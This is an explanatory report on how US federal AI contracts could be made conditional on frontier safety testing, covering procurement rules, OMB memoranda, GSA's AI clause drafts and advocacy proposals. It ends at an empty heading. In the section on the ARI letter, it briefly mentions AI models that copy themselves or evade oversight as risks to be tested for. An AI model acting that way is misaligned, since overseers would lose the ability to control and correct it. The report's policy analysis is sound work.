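# Making Federal AI Contracts Conditional on Safety Testing and Safety Frameworks

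## How the government buys AI and where a safety condition can attach

Federal agencies in the United States buy AI systems by contract, much as they buy other software. An agency invites offers, picks a supplier and pays for a service over one or more years. Procurement rules let the government make demands of suppliers that few private customers could. Some researchers, advocates and legislators have proposed that agencies buy advanced AI only from developers that meet safety conditions, such as letting the government test their models, publishing a policy on dangerous capabilities, reporting serious incidents or guarding their systems against theft. Such a condition would directly affect only a company's federal business, and the company could still build and sell whatever the law otherwise allows.

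The proposals aim mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify under any reasonable definition, but the proposals set different minimum thresholds for inclusion. A safety framework is a developer's written policy that identifies dangerous capability levels, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will apply at each level.

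The government's own tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It works through voluntary agreements with AI companies. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments.

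### One purchase from need to payment

Suppose a civilian agency wants a language model to help its staff summarise case files. Program officials describe the need and look at what the market offers. A contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign for the government, then runs the purchase under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rules for buying.

An agency can include a safety condition as early as its description of what it needs, for example by asking for a summarising tool built on a model that CAISI has tested. Officials would have to ask how many suppliers could meet that condition. *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53* (Bradley, 2025), a memorandum from the Commerce Department's senior procurement executive, describes the current rules on stating needs as focused on commercial standards and as avoiding unnecessary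 limits on competition. Five large developers have signed up to CAISI, so the condition leaves room for competition. A requirement that only one company could meet would be much harder to defend.

The next step is the solicitation, the document that invites offers. The FAR's *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires it to state every factor that will affect the award and the relative importance of each, but the agency does not have to disclose its rating method. An agency that wants to favor developers who cooperate with CAISI must therefore say so in the solicitation, before offers arrive.

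During evaluation, the agency has broad discretion over which factors it uses to compare offers, within limits that matter for safety conditions. The factors must suit the particular purchase and help officials tell one proposal from another. Price counts in nearly every competition, and the solicitation must disclose whether all the other factors combined weigh significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The agency may then negotiate with a group of bidders who made the better offers, and at that stage a bidder without a CAISI agreement might promise to sign one.

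Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must make a responsibility determination, a finding that the bidder is capable, reliable and honest enough to have it. The officer must find a company nonresponsible unless there is a clear indication that it is responsible, according to Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a law firm's markup of the old FAR text against its 2025 replacement. The seven standards in the FAR's *9.104-1 General standards* cover matters such as finances, past performance, integrity and business ethics, and operational controls. The operational controls standard extends to "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed", which fits a factory better than an AI laboratory but does not obviously exclude one.

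The older text directed contracting officers to develop "special standards" of responsibility when a class of purchases needed them, for example where the work called for unusual expertise. An agency buying frontier models could have used that provision to require testing, but Schwabe's markup shows the whole provision struck out. The seventh general standard remains, which requires that the bidder be otherwise qualified and eligible under applicable laws and regulations. If Congress or a regulation made pre-release testing a requirement for federal suppliers, contracting officers would have to apply it under this standard without any further change to the rules.

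Part 9 also has long-standing procedures for qualifying products before award and for government testing of a "first article", an early unit that the government examines before it accepts the rest. Testing a product as a condition of buying it is therefore an old idea in federal purchasing, though what CAISI tests for is new.

The contract's clauses start to bind when the parties sign at award. A language model differs most from a desk or a truck during performance, because the supplier will probably replace the model several times before the contract ends. If the first version passed a test in January, that doesn't show that the version staff are using in October would pass. Only a term that applies during performance can cover later versions.

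The government can also attach conditions to payment, the last step. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to identify the requirements in its memorandum on political neutrality in AI models "as material to eligibility and payment under the contract", as quoted in GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. The label is meant to support termination if a supplier refuses to correct a breach, and it also has consequences for false claims. An agency could label a safety clause the same way.

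Agencies often skip much of this by placing an order against a pre-negotiated contract in the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA has already vetted the supplier and settled most of the terms. A safety condition can therefore attach when GSA admits a seller to the catalogue or when the agency writes its order.

### The same requirement in three forms

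Most safety conditions will take one of three forms. A condition of eligibility is one a supplier must meet to win the contract. An evaluation factor is optional, but meeting it improves a bidder's rating. A contract clause binds the supplier during performance. For example, the condition that a developer give CAISI access before release can take any of these forms.

| Form | How it might read | If the developer gives no access |
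|---|---|---|
| Condition of eligibility | "The agency will consider only models to which the developer gave CAISI access before release." | The offer is out, whatever its price or quality. |
| Evaluation factor | "The agency will rate an offer more highly if the developer gave CAISI access to the model before release." | The offer scores lower and can still win. |
| Contract clause | "The contractor shall give CAISI access to each new version of the model before releasing it." | The contractor is in breach, and the agency may end the contract. |

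Eligibility conditions and evaluation factors mostly concern what a developer has already done, and they stop applying once the agency signs the contract. A contract clause covers what the developer does afterward, but it binds only the winning bidder. A drafter who wants models tested throughout a five-year contract therefore needs a clause, plus an eligibility condition or evaluation factor if the losing bidders should also give CAISI access.

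Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, calls the first form a floor and the second a discriminator. She argues that a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone has announced a mandate, and that it tends to become a floor later. The evaluation rules give some support to the claim that discriminators become floors, because a factor has to distinguish between proposals. Once every serious bidder has a CAISI agreement, the factor no longer does that, and the agency can either drop it or easily make the agreement compulsory. Whether companies adjust early depends on how the agency weights the factor. If price counts for significantly more than everything else, a cheap offer from an untested developer will beat a more expensive one from a tested developer, and developers will have less reason to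 get tested.

A practical difficulty with the eligibility form is that the contracting officer must find out whether the access took place. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop reporting publicly on its assessments. If CAISI no longer reports publicly, the officer would need confirmation from CAISI or a signed statement from the bidder. CAISI may already have a way to provide that confirmation, since it agreed in March 2026 to support the evaluation needs of USAi, the GSA platform where agencies test and adopt AI.

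### Conditions on the model and conditions on the company

"The developer gave CAISI access before release" can mean two things, which the table does not distinguish. It can mean that CAISI had access to the model now on offer, which is a condition on the product. It can also mean that the developer gives CAISI access to all its frontier models before releasing them, including those it never sells to the government. This second reading is a condition on the company.

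Under a product condition, a developer could comply fully by submitting one well-behaved model for testing and selling it to agencies, while releasing a more capable model to the public with no outside test. A company condition would also cover the second model. Most advocates are mainly concerned with that model, since the dangers they have in mind (cyberattacks, biological weapons) do not depend on who the customer is. Requiring a published safety framework is almost inherently a company condition, because the framework describes how the developer treats every model it trains.

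Purchasing law more easily supports conditions on the product than on the company that makes it. Evaluation factors must suit the particular purchase, so an agency would have to justify rating a summarising tool as better value because its maker also submitted an unrelated model for testing. Questions about the company fit best under responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* treats responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, and price and qualifications as attributes of the offer. Even so, the determination mostly concerns whether this contractor will perform this contract. Tillipman thinks a contracting officer may weigh participation in government testing where it bears on capability, operational controls, security or performance, which is a significant limit. Whether the executive branch could go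 further without a new statute is a separate legal question.

A condition on a company also has to specify which company it covers, because a clause about "the contractor's" models could fail to cover the developer. The bidder may be a reseller that has never trained a model, or it may be a subsidiary. The responsibility rules treat affiliated firms as separate entities, though contracting officers must consider an affiliate's past performance and integrity where these may count against the bidder.

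Product conditions sometimes spread beyond federal sales on their own. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into all their products than to keep a separate federal line. Testing would spread the same way wherever the government buys the same model as everyone else, since one test would cover all customers, but it would not spread to models that developers keep out of the federal market.

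### Who writes the terms

Congress sets the basic rules for federal purchasing. Its statutes require competition, a preference for commercial products, and the evaluation of price and quality, and a new statute could add a safety condition for every agency at once. The President can direct agencies by executive order within the authority that Congress has granted. OMB then issues memoranda that tell agencies how to carry out the order and by when. These memoranda are addressed to agencies, so they affect a supplier only when an agency puts their requirements into a solicitation or contract.

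The FAR Council is responsible for the FAR. According to the American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the council includes OMB and its procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA. Agencies add their own supplements, such as the Defense Department's DFARS and GSA's GSAR. Contracting officers rank below these bodies but have more freedom than their position suggests, because they draft the individual solicitations.

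Formally changing the FAR requires publishing a proposed rule, taking comments and publishing a final rule. A deviation is quicker. Under the FAR's *Subpart 1.4*, deviations include any contracting policy, practice or clause that is inconsistent with the FAR, as well as policies that control contracting relationships but are not in an agency's own regulations. An individual deviation affects one contract action, while a class deviation affects more than one and so could cover every AI contract that a department signs. The head of a civilian agency, or a senior delegate, can authorise a class deviation after consulting a government-wide council. If the agency wants the change to be permanent, it should propose a FAR revision.

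The administration has recently used class deviations to overhaul the entire FAR. After a 2025 executive order called for a simpler FAR, the FAR Council posted replacement text part by part, and agencies adopted it. Bradley's memorandum did this for Commerce, CAISI's parent department, replacing fourteen earlier memoranda with a single deviation for all 53 parts. Formal rulemaking followed, and OMB (2026) announced the first batch of proposed rules in June. The law firm Wiley records a second batch on 18 September in its tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), and expects the last before the end of the year. Meanwhile, numerous agencies have been issuing solicitations and contracts on the new terms, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*.

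The executive branch has shown that it can replace purchasing terms across the government within months and without a finished rulemaking. It could add a safety condition this way, but a later administration could remove it just as fast. The rewrite also centralised power. Under the replacement text, as Bradley summarises it, a class deviation needs the FAR Council's approval unless the agency is carrying out an executive or statutory direction specific to that agency. A department that wanted a CAISI clause in all its AI contracts would therefore find it harder to add one now than in 2024.

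Agencies can still use their own supplements. In March 2026 GSA circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers "must insert" in solicitations and contracts for AI. GSA labelled it a deviation from the GSAR. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA bypassed ordinary rulemaking and took comments through the routine process for refreshing its catalogue, with a very short window. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that by June, after hearing from industry, GSA had issued a revised draft whose new title limited it to data within large language models.

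### Three routes to a requirement

Tillipman sorts the ways in which a voluntary safety practice could become a federal requirement into three, in descending order of formality and visibility.

Congress can pass a statute, as it did with Section 508. This is the cleanest route, but she doubts Congress will ever pass one for frontier-model testing.

The second route is formal executive action. A president signs an order, OMB issues a memorandum, and the acquisition system implements them through FAR amendments, supplements or deviations. The 2025 order against "woke AI" has already followed this process. OMB wrote a memorandum on "Unbiased AI Principles", and the Department of Energy then issued an acquisition letter that makes compliance material to eligibility for award and payment, with a clause that flows down to subcontractors at every tier. That order has little to do with dangerous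 capabilities, but the same process would work equally well for a testing requirement.

Tillipman points to two older schemes in which executive policy of this kind became a binding requirement. FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services, began as OMB guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling those services to agencies, and was later written into statute. The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors goes back to a 2010 executive order. Both are good evidence that federal assurance schemes become binding, but weaker evidence about how quickly, since the defense scheme took at least a decade to go from the order to a contract clause, with industry resisting much of the way.

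The third route is informal terms in individual contracts, which require no new rule. An agency can include participation in government testing in its evaluation criteria, a contracting officer can consider it when deciding whether a bidder is responsible, or a main contractor can demand it from its suppliers. Tillipman expects the voluntary testing in the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI to become a contract condition this way. The order provides for developers to volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government access and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. She notes that the main frontier developers already sell to the government, want to sell more, and had just seen a contract dispute with Anthropic lead to a Pentagon supply-chain-risk designation and a government-wide order to stop using its technology. A court has since temporarily blocked both actions.

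Tillipman had criticized the informal route three months earlier in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), calling regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate" as a way to govern AI. Terms that agencies settle one vendor at a time are hard for outsiders to see and harder to challenge. When one contracting officer writes a term into a solicitation, the next officer does not have to include it.

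## What federal AI contracts have required since 2024

The Biden White House wrote the first government-wide terms for AI contracts in two 2024 OMB memoranda. The first, M-24-10, issued in March, mostly governed how agencies use AI. It set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, and "safety-impacting" uses, such as controlling part of the electrical grid. An agency had to assess the system's likely impact, test it under realistic conditions, arrange an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it. Agencies had until December 2024 to do this or stop using the system, unless they had a waiver or an extension.

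These duties fell on agencies, but M-24-10 also gave nonbinding advice about vendors that came closer to frontier safety testing than anything in the later memoranda. OMB encouraged agencies to add risk management terms to contracts for generative AI, especially for "dual-use foundation models", the Biden-era name for very capable general-purpose models that could threaten national security. It suggested that agencies require adequate testing and safeguards, and ask vendors for the results of internal or external tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The risks OMB listed were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs, so an agency could have followed the advice without asking about biological weapons.

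M-24-18, issued in September 2024, set binding rules for how agencies bought AI. If an agency bought AI for a rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, the contract had to secure the documentation and access the agency needed to carry out the minimum practices. The vendor also had to report serious incidents and malfunctions, generally within 72 hours. These terms applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, but two months earlier President Trump had ordered OMB to revise both memoranda. The replacements came out on 3 April, so the Biden purchasing terms applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks, too short a time to learn whether vendors would have accepted them.

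### What the 2025 memoranda changed

M-25-21 replaced the memorandum on agency use, and M-25-22 replaced the one on purchasing. Despite the change of administration, they kept much of the old structure. OMB merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must still test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train staff, ensure a human can intervene and offer people a way to appeal.

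In the testing that M-25-21 calls "pre-deployment", an agency checks whether a tool works for the agency's own purpose, such as sorting benefit claims. CAISI instead examines what a model can do for any user, usually before the developer releases it. An agency could therefore pass a claims-sorting tool under the memorandum even if no outside party had ever tested its underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

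OMB dropped the duties to look for and reduce discrimination and to let people opt out of AI decisions in favor of a human. It also dropped the 72-hour rule and the advice to ask makers of dual-use foundation models for red-teaming results. Losing that advice matters most for safety conditions because it was the only passage specifically about the most capable models.

M-25-22 still addresses vendor lock-in, meaning contracts that make it hard to switch suppliers, and still limits training commercial models with government data. It added a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States. The clause GSA drafted in March 2026 takes its definition of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22 and requires contractors to provide whatever an agency needs for the impact assessment under M-25-21.

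### From risk to the content of outputs

In July 2025 the President signed Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", which shifted contract terms from how agencies use a model to what the model writes. Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, it should be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs. The order also required contracts to make a vendor pay to decommission its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem.

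OMB followed with guidance, M-26-04, in December 2025. It requires agencies to obtain documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a model card or similar summary of how the model was built and how it performs. Agencies must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Developers that publish system cards for safety reasons already have much of this paperwork, and those cards often include dangerous-capability results. But M-26-04 requires the documents so that agencies can judge neutrality and accuracy, and a vendor that discloses nothing about biological or cyber risks could still comply.

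Breaching the neutrality requirements has more serious consequences for a vendor than anything in the 2024 memoranda. OMB had agencies label the requirements "material", as the Energy Department did in its acquisition letter, which means that compliance affects the government's decisions to award the contract and pay the bills. A contractor that knowingly bills the department while in breach therefore risks a fraud claim as well as losing the contract. No federal contract term on dangerous capabilities has had comparable backing. Neutrality is also an awkward standard to enforce this strictly, because reasonable people disagree about when an answer is neutral. Whether a developer gave CAISI access to a model is a plain question of fact.

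### The GSA clause, draft by draft

GSA combined these policies in a single clause, 552.239-7001. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026, but most accounts begin with the 6 March version. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

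The March draft applied to all contracts for AI capabilities and required contractors to disclose every AI system they used on the work. It banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. It gave the government a license to use the system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

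The refusal rule could have worked against safety conditions. A developer's decision to block help with pathogen design is arguably a discretionary policy, and so are many of the safeguards in a typical safety framework. GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers could probably have kept refusals trained into the model, but separate filters that screen requests and answers would have been open to challenge. The draft allowed the parties to soften the rule in an individual order by agreeing to revise its paragraph, but it did not allow them to revise the paragraph on unbiased outputs.

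Under another term in that paragraph, which has had less attention, contractors were to make commercial efforts, on request, to implement "to the maximum extent possible" any OMB directive on AI systems issued during the contract. If OMB had later issued a memorandum on frontier testing, an agency could have invoked it under contracts it had already signed. Drafters who want safety conditions to apply to existing vendors could copy that term.

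The industry reacted so strongly that GSA rewrote the clause and published it again on 17 June, this time in the Federal Register with comments open until 3 August. The Professional Services Council, a trade body for contractors, welcomed several of the changes but asked for a clearer scope, a phased timetable and lower compliance costs (PSC 2026). Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

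GSA issued the current version on 28 September as a class deviation. The table is based on the March text and, for the later versions, on accounts by law firms and the trade press. The most complete accounts are Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | September 2026 clause |
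|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign components | Banned | Ban removed; risk-based screening of foreign ownership | Contractor must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for a foreign government |
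| Vendor refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Rule dropped | No reported return of the rule |
| Outputs | Commercial efforts to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Must be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan; no bias introduced through training or configuration | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
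| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, with notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

In most rows, the terms became easier for vendors. The output rule became stricter in June, when GSA replaced March's "commercial efforts" standard with an obligation to ensure neutrality, but GSA dropped most of the rule's language in September. Pullin and colleagues noted that the June text dropped the refusal rule and the any-lawful-purpose license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the narrower license, the cap and the right to notice before termination among the main protections that contractors gained. The duties that GSA passes to subcontractors and the exceptions for open models also changed with each draft.

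The government's right to suspend use of a model became stronger. In March and June, it could stop using a model until the vendor resolved its performance issues, but in September it reserved the right to stop at any time without needing a reason. This is the most useful power in the clause for an agency worried about a newly discovered danger in a model, and the agency doesn't have to prove a breach to use it.

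### Testing and notice of changes

The clause gives the government a right to test a vendor's system, but only once it is a customer. The March draft let the government run automated assessments at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", using its own benchmarks. The vendor had to supply the tools, and the government did not have to reveal its methods. The September version keeps the right to run automated assessments, whose subjects still include bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government".

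That last phrase is broad enough to cover a test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and CAISI might run one. But CAISI would be testing a model already on sale to everyone, with the vendor's safeguards on, and the government's remedy would be to end its own use of the model. Pre-deployment testers usually want earlier access, and often a version without safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

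The other term with some bearing on safety requires vendors to give notice of changes. In both March and September, GSA required vendors to report within seven calendar days any change that materially increases output bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. The September clause also requires 30 days' written notice before a material change such as adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If an outside developer decides to retire a model, the contractor must report the decision within five business days.

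These notices partly address models that change during a contract. The agency learns that a new version is coming and can test or suspend it, but the vendor doesn't have to show that the new version passed any tests. The seven-day duty also leaves the vendor to decide whether a change has weakened its guardrails enough to trigger it.

The GSA clause has separate terms on security incidents, with a 72-hour deadline similar to the one in M-24-18. These terms concern threats to government data, while the Biden rule covered serious malfunctions of the AI system.

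### Where the clause applies now

The class deviation became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October 2026. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), an earlier version of the memorandum that now contains the clause, describes GSA's procedure for such changes. Contracting officers may use new language before its effective date and may add it to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning the government should give the contractor something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

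Koses's memorandum also limits what GSA can easily add. Under the 2025 overhaul, agencies must minimise rules that do not rest on a statute or an executive order, are not essential to sound procurement, or do not match the new FAR text. The output rule was based on an executive order, but a GSA official would find it harder to cite one for a frontier-testing requirement, because the June 2026 order on frontier AI provides only for voluntary access.

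The clause would reach most sellers through the Multiple Award Schedule, but GSA has repeatedly delayed adding it. GSA first planned to include it in Refresh 31, one of its periodic updates to the schedule's terms, then moved it to Refresh 32 after the March complaints, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. GSA now intends to use Refresh 34, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) gave 6 November as the date for that update. On 17 November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described the inclusion as a plan.

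GSA would offer the clause to all existing Schedule holders at once through a mass modification. A company can decline, but the law firm Bradley (2026) warns that GSA may then refuse to extend its whole Schedule contract. This makes any condition added this way close to compulsory for companies that want to keep selling through the Schedule.

Formal rulemaking has yet to follow. GSA has promised a public comment period, but as of early October it had set no dates.

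### What the clause leaves out

The March draft is nine pages long and contains no requirement for a safety framework or for testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The word "safety" appears twice, in the duty to give notice of weakened guardrails and in the list of things the government may assess. Model weights come up once, in the sentence limiting the refusal rule. The documentation terms call for system cards or something equivalent, and for the methods the vendor uses to detect breaches of the unbiased AI principles.

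Accounts of the September version describe no such requirements either. Its security duties protect government data. It mentions weights only for models customised for the government, and the contractor must delete those weights when the contract ends. The security duties don't cover the developer's own base model, the likely target of theft.

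## Proposals from think tanks, researchers and advocates

Most of the plans that advocates and researchers have published for overseeing frontier AI ask Congress to regulate developers directly, and few tie a safety duty to federal contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans in June 2026, and Anthropic's includes a testing regime modelled on aviation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

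The proposals that involve federal purchasing, or the testing that a purchasing condition would rely on, differ in which developers they cover, what a developer must do, who judges the result, whether the developer must pass or only take part, what happens if it fails, and whether the plan needs Congress to act.

### The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made the most direct request in a letter from its president, Brad Carson, to President Trump on 11 May 2026. The letter followed press reports that the White House intended to screen frontier models before their public release. Officials were worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier.

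Carson wanted the screening to cover developers rather than individual models. He argued that today's systems get their abilities from a mix of base models, computing power and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), so a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date. He proposed covering any developer that had spent $100 million or more on compute for frontier training in the preceding 12 months, and any frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or more from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so that a developer could not avoid screening by splitting up.

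The administration was already focusing on cyberattacks. Carson asked it to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons at a minimum, and to consider other dangers such as models that copy themselves or evade oversight. Under the proposal, CAISI's parent agency would write the test methods and disclosure formats, and CAISI would have at least an advisory role until Congress set up a dedicated agency.

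To enforce this, Carson suggested making federal contracts conditional on a developer completing the pre-release evaluation and receiving "a greenlight for release". In *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, a Reuters report on the letter, Godoy (2026) took this to mean that companies must pass the review to be eligible. That requirement would be much stricter than CAISI's existing agreements, under which developers take part in evaluations but can't fail them.

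Carson's letter does not name the official who would give the greenlight or the test result that would rule it out. It also does not explain whether a developer refused a greenlight for one model would lose its contracts for older, approved models. If so, a single refusal could end the company's entire federal business. If not, agencies could keep buying the older models while the developer sold the refused one to everyone else. In either case, the contract condition could not stop the developer from releasing the refused model.

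Carson also proposed that reviewers from a government body recuse themselves when that body is in litigation, a contract dispute or an enforcement action against the company under review. The Pentagon was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, so the rule would have barred its staff from helping decide whether an Anthropic model was fit for release. But the rule covers only the body in the dispute. The order to stop using Anthropic's technology applied to the whole government, and Commerce Department reviewers answer to the same President as the Pentagon's.

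Other safeguards in the letter include a public catalogue of test methods and findings, excluding trade secrets and dangerous details, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Carson also asked for incident reporting, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, which a test before release could not have caught. He did not make incident reporting a condition of contracts.

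ARI thought the administration could impose the contract condition itself, but did not want to rely on an executive order that the next president could reverse. Carson asked for a statute to make the whole regime permanent, with an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could issue civil penalties.

The June order gave ARI much less than it had asked for. Companies can decline the order's 30-day review, held before other "trusted partners" get a new model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ARI has since concentrated on legislation. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, its list of minimum conditions for a federal law, includes mandatory standards and tests that models must pass, but it doesn't mention contracts. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover only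 "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Which developers the ARI thresholds would catch

A developer needs to meet only one of the two thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly meet both. Meta's AI revenue is hard to separate from its advertising business, but its spending on training should qualify it anyway, and xAI's probably would too. Microsoft and Amazon each earn far more than $500 million from AI services. Both also train their own models, so whether they are covered depends on whether those count as frontier models, a term the letter does not define.

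The definition matters even more for Nvidia, which publishes models but earns most of its money from chips. If its models count as frontier models and its chips count as AI products, it is far over the revenue threshold. Palantir sells a lot of AI software to agencies but would probably not be covered, because the threshold applies only to frontier developers and Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models.

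Four kinds of developer could be missed:

- A laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which is not focused on releasing products, could be caught only by its compute spending. Developers do not usually publish that figure, so the government would have to ask for it.
- A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model. If it spends $20 million on further training, it is well below the threshold, even if the result is nearly as capable as the leading models.
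- A specialist developer. Models built for biological design can be much cheaper to train than general-purpose ones, and university groups build some of them. ARI wants biological risks tested, but its thresholds would leave these models out.
- A foreign developer with no federal business. The letter has no nationality limit, so a large Chinese laboratory could be covered on paper. It would have no federal contracts to lose.

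The thresholds therefore exempt small companies, which Carson wanted to spare from any oversight, but cover the developers most likely to build the next Mythos. The gaps are mostly at companies that would be hard to influence through a contract condition anyway.

### Audits and insurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors, rather than the government, should verify developers' safety and security claims. These experts would have deep access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it protects its systems.

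The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and it describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

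Two of their eight recommendations concern purchasing. The first is that governments require audits before buying AI services, with particularly strong requirements for high-stakes areas such as health and defense. The buyer would specify the assurance level, the risks to examine and the accreditation an auditor needs. The second is that governments require frontier companies to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They expect insurance to create demand for audits, since businesses that know they are exposed have a financial reason to prefer audited models. But they think insurance is better suited to the risks of deploying and using AI than to the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models, so it would do least about the dangers that most concern advocates.

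The paper would require audits but does not specify which findings should prevent a purchase, and it acknowledges that existing rules contain few substantive standards to audit against. An auditor would often have to measure a company against its own policies, which favors companies with undemanding ones. The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so an agency would need new audits throughout a contract.

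Brundage and colleagues write that procurement policies, "no matter how strong", are unlikely to deal fully with the risks from frontier AI, because some developers do not sell to government agencies. They see procurement as a middle ground between doing nothing and a mandate for the whole industry. Some of the authors work for organisations that test models or for a company that works on AI insurance, and these employers might gain business from the recommendations. The authors state that they do not all endorse every claim in the paper.

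### Who should do the testing

Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. Tillipman objects that if agencies turn this process into a contract condition, a company could lose business because of a standard it can't see. The order gives developers no right to the results and no way to challenge them.

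Tillipman would keep the test questions and attack methods secret but publish the standard itself. CAISI would write a common methodology, accredited private assessors would carry out the tests, and the NSA would supply its knowledge of threats through a classified annex. Splitting the work this way would avoid giving one institution early access to every powerful model. Tillipman thinks CAISI needs more resources and a basis in statute to do this, so her design would work best with help from Congress. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public threshold based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

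Tillipman points out that the covered designation is a risk label and does not mean that a model is safe. An agency could require developers to submit models for assessment, but requiring the designation itself would make no sense because it would reward the more dangerous models. ARI's greenlight would need a separate judgment that a model is safe enough to release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a memo from the group's AI safety fellowship, would keep the decision with the NSA but move the testing to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would test models against the classified benchmarks and report whether each model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined. The memo roughly estimates a cost of $30–75 million for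 the first year, with 15–30 evaluations a year at the start. It does not choose CAISI as the tester, citing CAISI's small budget and staff.

These centers do not depend on AI companies for money, so they are more independent of developers than paid auditors would be. They are less independent of the government, since the Defense Department would fund the work and the NSA is part of that department. According to the memo, developers who can't see the benchmarks may decide that volunteering is not worth the time. The memo does not propose a contract condition, but one might solve this problem, since federal contracts would give developers a stronger reason to take part.

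### Two proposals from 2024

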